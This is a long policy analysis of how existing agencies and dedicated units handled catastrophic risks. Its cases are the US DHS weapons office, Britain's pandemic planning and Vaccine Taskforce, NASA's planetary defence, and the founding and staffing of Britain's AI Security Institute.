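The second Trump administration proposed abolishing the department's Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. The office's head from 2023 to 2025 objected in The Hill's *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office* that it was a small but vital defence against catastrophic attacks. The department could not close the office on its own, because Congress had for years barred it from spending money on certain reorganisations without permission. Painter (2026), in *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations*, explains that the 2026 spending act added an exception for this office. The rule blocked the closure only until the act became law on 30 April 2026.

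Before the act passed, the administration's latest budget request proposed moving most of the office's work into a new office in the department's cybersecurity agency. Congress instead divided programmes worth about $375 million among seven parts of the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026). FEMA, which had recently lost a sixth of its staff, got about $217 million of this, including training and biological programmes. Customs got the portals, and the research directorate got the laboratory work.

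The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement, *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, tells the secretary to appoint a coordinator for all these threats and to brief Congress within 90 days on how to avoid any loss of function. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, thinks replacing an assistant secretary with a civil service coordinator will greatly reduce the work's influence in the department, though he considers some of the transfers sensible. Customs officers, for instance, already operate the portals.

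By September 2026, DHS's research directorate had made detecting biological threats one of its three main priorities. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* that the directorate plans to add test sites, possibly in Austin, Miami and Seattle, and to create posts to lead the work in HSARPA, the department's weak copy of DARPA.

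## Pandemics: Britain's health ministry and the Vaccine Taskforce

Before 2020, the Department of Health and Social Care, the ministry responsible for the National Health Service in England, was mainly responsible for preparing Britain for a pandemic. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the government's chief scientific adviser decided that the department could not also run the search for a vaccine. The government gave the search to a new Vaccine Taskforce in a different ministry, and in December Britain began vaccinating people before any other European country. The taskforce faced the same hazard in the same country as the department, but it worked during an emergency, whereas the department had prepared in quiet years.

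### Planning for influenza

British governments assign each kind of emergency to a lead department, and the health department led on pandemics. This was close to an added mandate, although the department had a small preparedness team and one of its agencies, Public Health England, had staff who planned and ran exercises. Neither could make other ministries prepare.

They planned mostly for influenza, and past experience gave them good reason to. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry into the pandemic, puts British deaths at 228,000 in the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 and about 37,500 in the one of 1968 to 1970. SARS and MERS, two dangerous coronaviruses that appeared after 2000, had caused nine British cases and three deaths between them. Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, accepts that influenza was the biggest predictable risk, but says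 it should not have crowded out planning for nearly everything else.

Because the government planned for a new influenza virus, its 2011 strategy assumed that nobody could stop the disease from spreading through the country. Officials therefore planned to treat the sick, keep services running and bury the dead. They gave little thought to mass testing, contact tracing or closing schools and businesses for months.

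The government tested its pandemic plans in Exercise Cygnus, from 18 to 20 October 2016. According to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2017), more than 950 people took part, from the health department, 12 other departments, the health service and local emergency groups. The organisers set the exercise in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic, so participants could not practise containing an early outbreak. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) concluded that some key services could not expand in a crisis. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, and local officials doubted that the care system could cope. In the spring of 2020 hospitals discharged large numbers of patients to care homes, many without a Covid-19 test.

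Exercise Cygnus produced 22 detailed recommendations. Public Health England did not assign them to anyone, and only suggested that the appropriate organisations review them to see "if any further action is appropriate". The Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A about Exercise Cygnus*, published in October 2020, reported that the department had accepted all 22 recommendations and had "taken forward" actions on each. But evidence to the inquiry showed that officials had completed only eight of the recommendations by June 2020. Both statements can be true, because starting work on a recommendation counts as taking it forward.

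Brexit was one reason for the delay. From 2018, departments moved staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, and some pandemic work stopped. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, argued that the no-deal planning also helped, because officials learned where the country's medicines came from. Still, the episode fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model well, since Brexit had a date and ministers asked about it constantly.

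Finishing the other 14 recommendations would have helped only somewhat. Work after Cygnus produced a draft emergency law, which officials adapted into the Coronavirus Act of March 2020, and more capacity in social care might have saved lives. But an exercise set in the seventh week of an imagined influenza pandemic was unlikely to lead Britain to build a system for testing and tracing.

### The inquiry's findings on preparedness

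In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world. Hallett concluded that it was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, not just a coronavirus. The main reasons she gives are these:

- The institutions responsible for emergency planning were "labyrinthine in their complexity".
- The 2011 strategy was the government's only one for a pandemic. It was out of date, said too little about prevention or about the social and economic costs of a response, and ministers virtually abandoned it once Covid-19 arrived.
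- Officials had no system for testing, tracing and isolating people that they could expand quickly.
- Ministers, who often had no training in emergencies, heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough. Advisers lacked the freedom to dissent and fell into "groupthink".
- Planners paid too little attention to people who were already poor or unwell, and the government did not learn enough from earlier exercises and outbreaks.

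Hallett's account, with its "reams of documentation", points more to the difficulty of measuring preparation and the lack of anyone clearly in charge of it than to the resistance Wilson described. She does not portray health officials as unwilling to work on pandemics. The faults also extended beyond one ministry, to the Cabinet Office, the scientific advisers and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A new pandemic agency would have had to work with all of them.

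Official figures recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19 in Britain by June 2023. Nobody knows how many of these deaths better preparation would have prevented. Hallett says only that some of the human and financial cost "may have been avoided".

### Three weeks from a text message to a taskforce

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, came up with the idea of a separate vaccine team. He had run research at the drug company GSK, but setting up operational teams was not part of his job as adviser. *Witness Statement of Alexandra Jones* (Jones, 2024), by the official who built the first version of the taskforce, gives the fullest account of what he did.

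Vallance had been discussing vaccines with other scientists since 22 January 2020. The health department was in charge of vaccine development, but he and others worried that it had too much else to do. When a vaccine already exists, a government mostly needs to buy and distribute doses, but for Covid-19 it also had to help scientists develop a vaccine, run large trials and find factories. The department had few people who knew how to do this.

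On 21 March the head of the BioIndustry Association, a trade body, asked Vallance whether central government could work with a taskforce of manufacturing experts. Three days later Vallance messaged Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, to propose a vaccine taskforce. "It can't all just sit in DHSC [the health department]," he wrote. Cummings agreed at once, and Vallance reported that the Treasury was supportive too.

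The next day the head of the civil service agreed to place the work in the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which already dealt with drug companies and sponsored much of the country's research. Jones, the department's director of science, sent Vallance an outline on 27 March. A board of senior officials was in place by 1 April, advised by a second board of scientists, manufacturers and investors. The business secretary announced the taskforce on 17 April, 24 days after Vallance's message.

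This first version was too weak. Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor and one of the outside advisers, warned Vallance on 25 April that universities were negotiating with manufacturers on their own, without people who understood how to make vaccines in bulk. Some were talking to companies that would manufacture abroad, where governments might ban exports until their own citizens had been vaccinated. Bingham proposed a central, government-funded body to handle the contracts.

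On 5 May, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chose Bingham to chair the taskforce. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), she says she accepted the next day on conditions, including a clear mandate and a direct line to the prime minister. A senior defence official, Nick Elliott, became director general and ran the programme. He answered to the business department's top civil servant, who was accountable to Parliament for the money. Bingham could therefore take a problem to Johnson while Elliott dealt with the department.

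The taskforce was a dedicated unit, and Jones emphasises that it was never independent of government. The business department provided its personnel office, computers, security and auditors. But ministers changed several normal procedures for it:

- In June and July 2020 the department and the Treasury approved £5.23 billion for the whole programme, so the taskforce did not have to ask for money vaccine by vaccine.
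- A panel of officials inside the taskforce could approve investments of up to £50 million. Larger ones went to a single panel of ministers from the business and health departments, the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, instead of to each department in turn.
- The taskforce still had to write a full business case for each investment, but officials reviewed it much faster than usual.
- Specialists came on secondment or contract from drug companies, biotechnology firms and other parts of government. One group, from a Treasury-owned company that handles complicated deals, led the negotiations with manufacturers.

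Like ARPA, the taskforce borrowed experts from industry, and it faced the same objection about conflicts of interest. Johnson had appointed Bingham without an open competition. She was a partner in a firm that invests in biotechnology, and her husband was a Treasury minister. The business department made recruits declare their interests, and it tightened its checks after a review in November 2020. It gave the taskforce its own conflict-of-interest policy in March 2021, after the taskforce had signed its most important contracts.

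### Buying vaccines that might not work

In the spring of 2020 nobody knew whether any vaccine against Covid-19 would succeed. The taskforce ordered several before the trial results came in, knowing that it might waste much of the money. A cautious buyer would have waited for the results, but by then other countries would have bought the first year's supply.

Ordering several vaccines raises the chance that at least one will work. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each vaccine has a 20% chance of working and that the chances are independent. The chance of getting at least one working vaccine is then about 67% with five orders (1 − 0.8⁵) and about 87% with nine. The real chances were not independent, because most of the vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same protein on the virus. If targeting that protein had been a mistake, nearly all of them would have failed. The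 taskforce reduced the risk of shared failure by buying vaccines that used different technologies.

The Taskforce also chose vaccines by how soon they could be ready. It wanted vaccines that could enter human trials in 2020 and that factories, preferably British ones, could make in large quantities (UK Vaccine Taskforce, 2020). It put Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine ahead of Moderna's, which used similar technology, because Moderna's might reach Britain up to four months later.

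The figures below come from two audits by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020) reports that the taskforce first planned to buy up to 12 vaccines and later cut this to nine. *The rollout of the COVID-19 vaccination programme in England* (2022) covers the following year.

| | December 2020 | End of October 2021 |
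|---|---|---|
| Contracts or agreements | Five vaccines | Six suppliers |
| Doses secured | Up to 267 million | More than 340 million |
| Cost of vaccines | £2.9 billion expected under signed contracts | £2.9 billion spent |
| Adults in England with two doses | None | 85% |

The medicines regulator authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, just over eight months after Vallance's message. By October 2021 the whole programme, including giving the injections, had spent £5.6 billion of the £8.3 billion available until March 2022. Health officials estimated that vaccination had prevented as many as 128,000 deaths by the end of September 2021.

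### How much credit belongs to the taskforce?

Those deaths measure the effect of vaccines, which Britain would have had without a taskforce. An American company and a German one developed the Pfizer vaccine. Oxford University scientists had started work on a vaccine before Vallance proposed the taskforce, and began human trials six days after the business secretary announced it. In *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, her April 2026 summary of the inquiry's findings on vaccines, Hallett praises the taskforce but lists it as one cause among several. The others include decades of research, the country's clinical trial system, a medicines regulator that found faster ways to review evidence, and the government's willingness to pay for vaccines that might fail.

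The health department contributed to several parts of the vaccine effort. The medicines regulator is one of its agencies. The health service gave 87 million doses in England by the end of October 2021, more than six times as many as in the previous annual influenza campaign. Before the pandemic, the department had set up the UK Vaccine Network, which supported Oxford's work on a MERS vaccine that used the same technology as Oxford's Covid-19 vaccine. This was one of the most useful preparations in the country, although the department had no plan for mass testing.

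The taskforce mainly made Britain's vaccine supply earlier and more certain. By the end of March 2021 nearly half of Britain's population had received a first dose, compared with roughly an eighth of the European Union's. Ordering early and in bulk probably accounts for much of this lead, though part of it came from Britain's decision to delay second doses so that more people could have a first. The European Union caught up later in the year, but being a few months ahead mattered a great deal in the winter, when the death rate was highest.

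Comparing the taskforce with the ministry's earlier planning is still unfair, because between 2011 and 2019 no prime minister would have given a pandemic team £5 billion or answered its chair's calls. The taskforce also had an unusually clear task, since everyone could see whether Britain had doses of a working vaccine. It began only after the disaster had started, with a motive and a measure of success that the ministry's planners had lacked. Its record is therefore good evidence about how to respond to a catastrophe, but hardly any about how to prepare.

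Other units set up in the same emergency make a better comparison. The health department got its own Therapeutics Taskforce, for drugs, in May 2020. A lawyer for clinically vulnerable families told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the drugs programme was slower and more bureaucratic than the vaccine programme and achieved less. The drugs programme's shortcomings hurt people with weak immune systems, whom vaccines often did not protect. Vallance was still pressing for a separate antivirals taskforce in March 2021, and the government announced one only on 8 April, almost a year after the Vaccine Taskforce.

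This suggests that a separate unit was not enough, and that the host department or the strength of the sponsor also mattered. But the lawyer was arguing a client's case, and the record is mixed. By June 2020, a British trial had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among seriously ill patients. Hallett reports an estimate that the drug had saved 22,000 lives in Britain by March 2021. The Vaccine Taskforce also shares the blame for the gap in protection. Jones says it kept responsibility for a preventive antibody treatment meant for about 500,000 people with weak immune systems, and the government never bought it.

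NHS Test and Trace, the other large new body of 2020, started in May with its own head, a great deal of outside help and a budget that reached £37 billion over two years, not all of which was spent. In March 2021, a parliamentary committee found no clear evidence that it had reduced infections. Its task was much harder than the Vaccine Taskforce's, since it depended on millions of people agreeing to stay at home, often without pay. Even so, its record makes it hard to attribute the Taskforce's success to newness, money or urgency alone.

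Luck also played a part. The inquiry asked Jones whether the taskforce would have existed under a chief scientific adviser with a different background. She was not sure, and warned that the next adviser might know nothing about biology or the drug industry.

### What became of the taskforce's expertise

Ministers had created the taskforce without a statute and could close it without one. They always meant it to be temporary. Bingham left in December 2020, as she had planned. The taskforce later became a joint unit of the business and health departments, and in June 2022 the government announced that permanent bodies would take over its work. Most of it went to the UK Health Security Agency, which had replaced Public Health England the year before and belongs to the health department. Responsibility for encouraging vaccine manufacturing in Britain went to the Office for Life Sciences, a unit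 the two departments already shared.

The taskforce's leaders had warned ministers about this stage in a December 2020 report, which called for a permanent system to develop, make and supply vaccines. According to Wise (2024), the report remained unpublished until Clive Dix, Bingham's former deputy and successor, sent it to a parliamentary committee more than three years later.

Some of the taskforce's capacity survived. The government set aside £429.5 million in 2021 for vaccine manufacturing and supply chains, and in December 2022 it signed a ten-year agreement with Moderna to make vaccines in Britain. The Office for Life Sciences now runs five health programmes with independent expert chairs, an arrangement copied from the taskforce. People planning Britain's AI Security Institute also used the taskforce as a model. But the government sold its unfinished vaccine manufacturing centre in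 Oxfordshire to an American company in 2022. Many of the outside specialists had been on secondment or short contracts, and such people take their knowledge with them when they leave.

By 2022 the taskforce's remaining job was to prepare for a future pandemic. Its separate head and staff did not protect it once ministers had other priorities, the same problem that had weakened the ministry's planning before 2020. Hallett wrote in April 2026 that the country must not allow the capability it had in 2020 "to wither". She wants a permanent panel of pharmaceutical experts to watch over it and future pandemic plans to provide for new taskforces from the start.

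### The statutory body that ministers declined to create

Hallett's first report, in July 2024, made ten recommendations. She wanted to abolish the lead-department system for emergencies that affect the whole country, and put a committee chaired by the prime minister or deputy prime minister in charge of preparing for them. She also recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. After each exercise, ministers would have to publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six, which would make it harder to neglect the recommendations as happened after Cygnus.

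The last of the ten, which she called the most important, was to create an independent statutory body to advise governments across the United Kingdom on preparing for civil emergencies. It would consult local health directors and charities. It could not order departments to act, so it would be closer to an outside inspector than to a new emergency agency. Still, such a body could have reported in 2018 that work on most of the Cygnus lessons was unfinished, and ministers would have found it hard to keep that from the public.

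The government responded in January 2025. Markson (2025) reported in *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* that it broadly agreed with the recommendations but avoided several important ones, including the new body. In a parliamentary debate, a minister accepted the need for independent advice and for "red teams", outsiders who look for flaws in official plans (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The minister said the Cabinet Office would do more about catastrophic risks, but departments would keep the lead on smaller emergencies because they had the best understanding, relationships and means of delivery. The vaccine campaign supports that argument, since the health service's existing network gave the injections, but it does not address Hallett's complaint that nobody outside government was checking whether departments had prepared.

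The UK government held a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025, nine years after Cygnus. In March 2026 it set out its other changes, including two standard Cabinet committees for a crisis, one for strategy and one for operations, and principles for setting up a taskforce in a long emergency. Ministers control these changes, so a later government could drop them without asking Parliament.

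The Cabinet Office now publishes a dashboard of progress on the inquiry's recommendations, last updated on 27 November 2026. Bereaved families launched their own tracker in September. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* explains that the families want to know whether the inquiry leads to changes that prevent the same mistakes, because winning an inquiry was never their final aim.

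## Asteroids: how NASA took on planetary defence

When Congress decided in the 1990s that someone should look for asteroids that might hit Earth, it gave the job to NASA instead of creating a new agency. NASA has since found nearly all the asteroids big enough to cause a global disaster, and in 2022 it became the first organisation to change an asteroid's orbit on purpose. Its headquarters did this with a tiny staff and, for the first decade, hardly any money. This record contradicts the claim that existing agencies fail at new catastrophic risks, although NASA badly missed the harder target Congress set in 2005.

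### A danger that astronomers can count

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that come within about 30 million miles of Earth's orbit. Most of those that reach Earth are small and burn up in the atmosphere. In February 2013, an object 18 metres wide exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, with the force of 30 atomic bombs, injuring more than 1,000 people. Larger objects are much rarer. The NASA estimates below come from *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), an audit by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

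| Width of object | Energy, in megatons of TNT | Average time between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 metres | More than 5 | 250 to 500 years |
| More than 140 metres | About 150 | 5,000 years |
| More than 1 kilometre | More than 100,000 | 1 million years |
| More than 10 kilometres | More than 100 million | 100 million years |

An official who serves for four years has about a 1 in 1,250 chance of seeing an asteroid wider than 140 metres hit Earth, so the incentive to prepare is even weaker than it is for a pandemic. But asteroids are easier to plan for in one respect. Once astronomers have measured an orbit well, they can calculate the risk of a collision over the next century, and nearly every object is harmless. Managers can therefore report what share of the dangerous asteroids they have found, while Britain's pandemic planners had no comparable number.

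### The targets of 1998 and 2005

In 1992 a NASA workshop reported that asteroids wider than one kilometre posed the greatest hazard, and that a survey could find most of them within a decade. A House committee asked NASA to do this in 1994, and NASA opened a programme office in 1998. The goal was to find 90% of these asteroids by 2008. *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a review by the US National Academies, found that NASA was close to the goal by 2009. For most of that time the search cost about $4 million a year.

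Congress set the harder target in December 2005, when it told NASA to survey near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide and aim to find 90% of them within 15 years. The law required the survey, which NASA "shall" run, but called the 90% only a "goal", according to the text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site. It also provided no money. A 140-metre asteroid reflects about a fiftieth as much light as a one-kilometre asteroid of the same colour at the same distance, so NASA needed much better telescopes to find asteroids that small.

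| Target | Share found near the deadline | Latest share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of objects wider than 1 kilometre by 2008 | Close to 90% in 2009 | About 95% in July 2014 |
| 90% of objects wider than 140 metres by the end of 2020 | About 40% in January 2019 | About 45% in April 2025 |

These shares depend on estimates of how many asteroids are still undiscovered, which astronomers keep revising. The 2014 audit put the share of 140-metre objects that NASA had found at about 10%. A later audit, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), puts it at 24% for the same month.

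### One manager and 64 funding agreements

In 2014 the auditors found that a single programme executive, with no staff at headquarters, was managing the whole effort. In the 2013 financial year the executive oversaw $20.5 million across 64 grants, contracts and other agreements. The executive picked the panels that reviewed proposals, recommended the winners, monitored their work and approved requests for more money. Superiors had always followed the executive's recommendations.

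The auditors questioned some of the spending, though they found no fraud. NASA had recently awarded $6.5 million over five years to a survey whose ability to find asteroids had declined steeply. The programme had no schedule with milestones and no cost estimates, so its managers could not say what they would need to meet the 2020 target. NASA had also made no formal agreements with the Defense Department or the National Science Foundation, though such agreements could have given it access to more telescopes.

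The programme was badly managed, but the people doing the technical work were good at it. The number of known near-Earth objects had grown from fewer than 500 in 1998 to more than 11,000. Much of the programme's capacity was outside headquarters. NASA paid observatories to search for objects and two teams of six people to process what they found. One team, at the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, collected observations from around the world. The other, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, calculated precise orbits and checked them for possible collisions.

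### More money, and a new office

NASA accepted the auditors' recommendation to create a formal programme, and officials used the recommendation to justify opening the Planetary Defense Coordination Office in January 2016. The office, a dedicated unit inside NASA's Planetary Science Division, pays for the searches, coordinates with other agencies and governments, and starts the warning process if an asteroid looks dangerous. Planetary defence got its own major budget line in the 2018 financial year.

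The figures up to 2019 come from *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019), an analysis for the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration. The 2023 figure comes from the 2025 audit, and the last two come from NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

| Financial year | Planetary defence budget, $ million | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | |
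| 2010 | 5.8 | |
| 2011 | 7.8 | |
| 2012 | 20.4 | More money for searches |
| 2013 | 20.5 | |
| 2014 | 40.5 | Search budget doubles |
| 2015 | 40.0 | |
| 2016 | 50.0 | New office opens |
| 2017 | 60.0 | |
| 2018 | 76.0 | Separate budget line |
| 2019 | 157.0 | $98 million for the DART mission |
| 2023 | 135.5 | |
| 2024 | 296.7 | $255.7 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope |
| 2026 (requested) | 304.2 | $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor |

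The budget had grown more than tenfold before the office opened, so the office cannot have caused that growth. Dreier thinks NASA's astronaut programme explains much of it. In early 2010 the White House cancelled a plan to return astronauts to the Moon and began considering asteroids as a destination. In the same budget request, it asked for five times as much money to look for asteroids. The next big increase, in the request for 2014, came with a plan to tow a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. The Chelyabinsk explosion probably did not cause that increase, because the White House had settled the request before the explosion.

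Congress paid for early work on DART, a test of deflecting an asteroid, before NASA formally proposed the mission. Dreier suspects that local interests played a part, since the Maryland laboratory that ran DART was finishing another spacecraft and had no planetary mission to follow it. The 2005 law alone had brought in almost no money. For five years after it passed, NASA spent less on searching for asteroids than on travel for its headquarters staff.

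The office stayed very small. In May 2025 it had one full-time civil servant, helped by a contractor and several part-time staff. Even so, NASA has signed agreements with four other federal agencies since 2014, and it holds an exercise with FEMA about every two years to practise for an impact.

### DART and the asteroid 2024 YR4

On 26 September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. NASA chose a pair because astronomers can time the smaller asteroid's orbit from the ground and quickly detect even a slight change. Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos. The impact shortened this by about 33 minutes, and NASA would have counted anything over 73 seconds as a success.

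The European spacecraft Hera reached the pair in late 2026 to examine the damage. ESA's *Hera's asteroid shows its crater face* reports that DART turned an entire side of Dimorphos into a flattened crater. An asteroid made of harder rock might respond differently, so one test does not prove the method would always work.

Deflecting an asteroid would also take years of warning, which is why the search for asteroids matters more than the spacecraft. By simple multiplication, changing an asteroid's speed by one centimetre per second would shift its position by about 3,000 kilometres after ten years, or roughly half the Earth's radius, but by only about 300 kilometres after one year.

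In early 2025, NASA had to use its warning system for 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide. A telescope in a NASA-funded survey had discovered it the previous December, and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's software calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. In January the probability passed 1%, the threshold at which a 2017 NASA policy requires the office to start notifying the White House, Congress and other agencies about any object wider than 10 metres. NASA also told the United Nations. When the auditors visited in 2014, NASA had no official procedure for these notifications.

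The probability rose to about 3% and then fell almost to zero in February, which was normal. The first observations left a wide band of places where the asteroid could be in 2032, and Earth took up a small part of that band. As new observations shrank the band, Earth took up more of it and the probability rose, until the band no longer included Earth. NASA published the rising figures anyway, and the false alarm did little harm.

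### The delays to NEO Surveyor

NEO Surveyor is a space telescope that NASA is building mainly to meet the 2005 target. It will detect the heat that asteroids give off, so it can find dark ones that reflect little sunlight and estimate asteroids' sizes more accurately. It can also search for asteroids in parts of the sky nearer the Sun, where glare prevents telescopes on the ground from detecting them.

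NEO Surveyor began with a concept study in 2016. In May 2021 NASA expected it to cost between $896 million and $991 million and to launch in the first half of 2026. But it needed $174.2 million for the 2023 financial year and got $90 million. *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* describes how NASA proposed a two-year delay just as the National Academies endorsed the mission in their ten-year plan for planetary science. When NASA committed to building it in November 2022, the estimated cost was $1.6 billion and the launch deadline was June 2028. Renegotiating contracts because of the delay added $136 million to their cost.

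The project has since kept to that schedule. The space columnist Leonard David gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. NASA (2026) reported in October that the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest part, was nearing its final form.

### Why NASA did better than other existing agencies

Looking for asteroids resembled work that people at NASA already valued. It needed telescopes, orbit calculations and spacecraft, and astronomers welcomed grants to do it. They could do this work without leaving their field, whereas FBI agents who moved from drug cases to counterterrorism had to give up the arrests that led to promotion.

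The fit was only partial, though, because planetary defence is meant to protect people and NASA's science directorate exists to explore. The NASA Office of Inspector General found that this had put planetary defence at a disadvantage when NASA chose missions and divided up money. Many scientists thought scarce funds should go to pure research, and planetary defence had to compete with prestigious projects such as the Perseverance Mars rover. In 2023 another NASA office drafted a study criticising how the agency organised the work, but never released it because it expected resistance from the science directorate and NASA's leaders. Wilson's theory would predict such friction when a task suits an agency's skills better than its purpose.

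The numerical targets also helped, because auditors, the National Academies and Congress could all see how far behind NASA was. In 2022 Congress told NASA to give NEO Surveyor priority and to report every year until it reached 90%. By contrast, the auditors found little or no means of measuring progress towards four of the eight goals in NASA's own planetary defence strategy. But a target with a deadline was not enough on its own, since the 2005 target had existed for five years before anyone proposed substantial funding for it.

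The separate budget line probably mattered most for the NEO Surveyor telescope, which had struggled to compete with purely scientific missions for selection. The line's value became clearer in 2025, when the White House proposed cutting planetary science by nearly a third from its 2024 level while slightly raising planetary defence. Congress rejected most of the science cuts and gave NEO Surveyor $300 million, more than the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. For 2027, a House committee has backed at least $283.7 million for the telescope, as *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027* reports. The telescope may also have been safe because it was half built and Congress had required it by law.

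Planetary defence funding is tied more to one project, a space telescope, than to the office itself. In NASA's 2025 plan, the funding falls from $346.3 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, when the telescope should be in space. The auditors warned that there may be no further planetary defence missions after it.

### The deadline NASA missed

Nearly two years before the 2020 deadline, NASA had found less than half of the objects the target required. The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* had concluded more than a decade before the deadline that the existing surveys could not meet it. In their final report in 2010, the academies attributed the expected shortfall to a lack of resources. They said NASA could still reach 90% by 2030, and that a space telescope would be the fastest way to do so. Twelve years later, NASA committed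 to building one.

Progress was slow even after the budget grew. The share of 140-metre objects found rose by only about five percentage points between January 2019 and April 2025, though revisions to the estimated total make the comparison rough. Much of the new money went to DART, which was not designed to find asteroids, and to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that has not yet launched. NEO Surveyor should take 10 to 12 years to raise the share found to 90%. If it launches in June 2028, NASA should reach that target between 2038 and 2040, almost two decades late. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a new telescope in Chile, may bring that date forward.

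A separate asteroid agency would have needed the same expensive telescope and could not have built one on $4 million a year. But its director would have had no Mars rovers to pay for and no reason to wait for the managers of the astronaut programme to take an interest in asteroids. The agency would probably have asked for the money sooner, though Congress might well have refused.

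## Britain's AI Security Institute

NASA already employed astronomers when Congress asked it to look for dangerous asteroids, but in June 2023 the British department responsible for AI employed only one person who had done research on frontier AI. Three years later, Britain's AI Security Institute, which began as a taskforce in that department, had more than 100 technical staff and was testing the leading American companies' models, often before release. It built this expertise quickly because it was a dedicated unit and didn't wait for an act of Parliament. Without an act, however, it has no legal power to make companies show it anything.

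### From one researcher to more than a hundred

In April 2023 the government committed an initial £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. On 18 June it named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the taskforce would research the safety of these systems and help Britain build its own abilities in them. By September safety had become the priority, and Hogarth described the mission as building a research team that could evaluate the risks of frontier AI.

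The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting in May 2023, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI was improving fast. Sunak recalled that the pace surprised "even them". The government had already committed the money by then, so the meeting cannot explain why the taskforce existed, though it may explain why safety soon became the priority.

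The early counts in the table come from progress reports by the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) and by Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*. The later counts come from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) and its website.

| Date | Event | Expertise at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Hogarth becomes chair | One researcher, with three years' experience |
| September 2023 | First progress report | More than 50 years of combined experience |
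| October 2023 | Second progress report | 150 years of combined experience |
| November 2023 | Sunak announces the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit | |
| May 2024 | Fourth progress report | More than 30 technical researchers |
| February 2025 | The institute becomes the AI Security Institute | |
| July 2026 | The institute moves to the centre of government | More than 100 technical staff |

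Counting years of combined experience makes a team look stronger, because one senior professor adds as much as several young engineers. Yarin Gal, the first research director, also kept a post at Oxford. The later headcounts and the institute's first output are better evidence. By the spring of 2024, less than a year after Hogarth arrived, the institute had tested a frontier model before its developer released it.

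### Why it could start so quickly

Sunak was the sponsor, and Hogarth reported jointly to him and to the technology secretary, much as Kate Bingham of the Vaccine Taskforce could take a problem straight to Boris Johnson. Sunak also gave up a senior official from his private office, Ollie Ilott, to be the taskforce's director. Ilott had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team and knew how to get things approved in Whitehall. Hogarth knew the people who build AI, but he wrote in his first report that he was "still learning how to speak 'civil service'", and he would probably have struggled without Ilott.

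The government allocated the £100 million specifically to the taskforce, so its budget was nearly ring-fenced. But the taskforce got fewer exemptions from normal government rules than its launch suggested. The June announcement promised it the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. Three months later, the Frontier AI Taskforce said it followed the same rules as the rest of government, with the usual Treasury controls and the department's top civil servant accountable for its spending. In 2024 Hogarth alluded to "the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

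Recruiting was harder than finding money, because AI companies were competing for the same few people. The institute can pay up to £145,000 a year, and more to its senior leaders. Most civil servants earn far less than that, but AI companies offer far more, and some staff gave up packages worth millions to join. The first recruits came from DeepMind, Microsoft and several non-profit research groups. Many presumably joined to work on AI risks, and davekasten hoped a new agency would attract people with that kind of motive.

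The taskforce also borrowed expertise, as ARPA had done. By October 2023 it had 11 partner organisations, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Its advisory board included a deputy national security adviser and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

Outside recruits brought the usual conflicts of interest. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies the institute tests, and agreed to sell such holdings when he took the job. He told The New York Times that the choice had been "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion.

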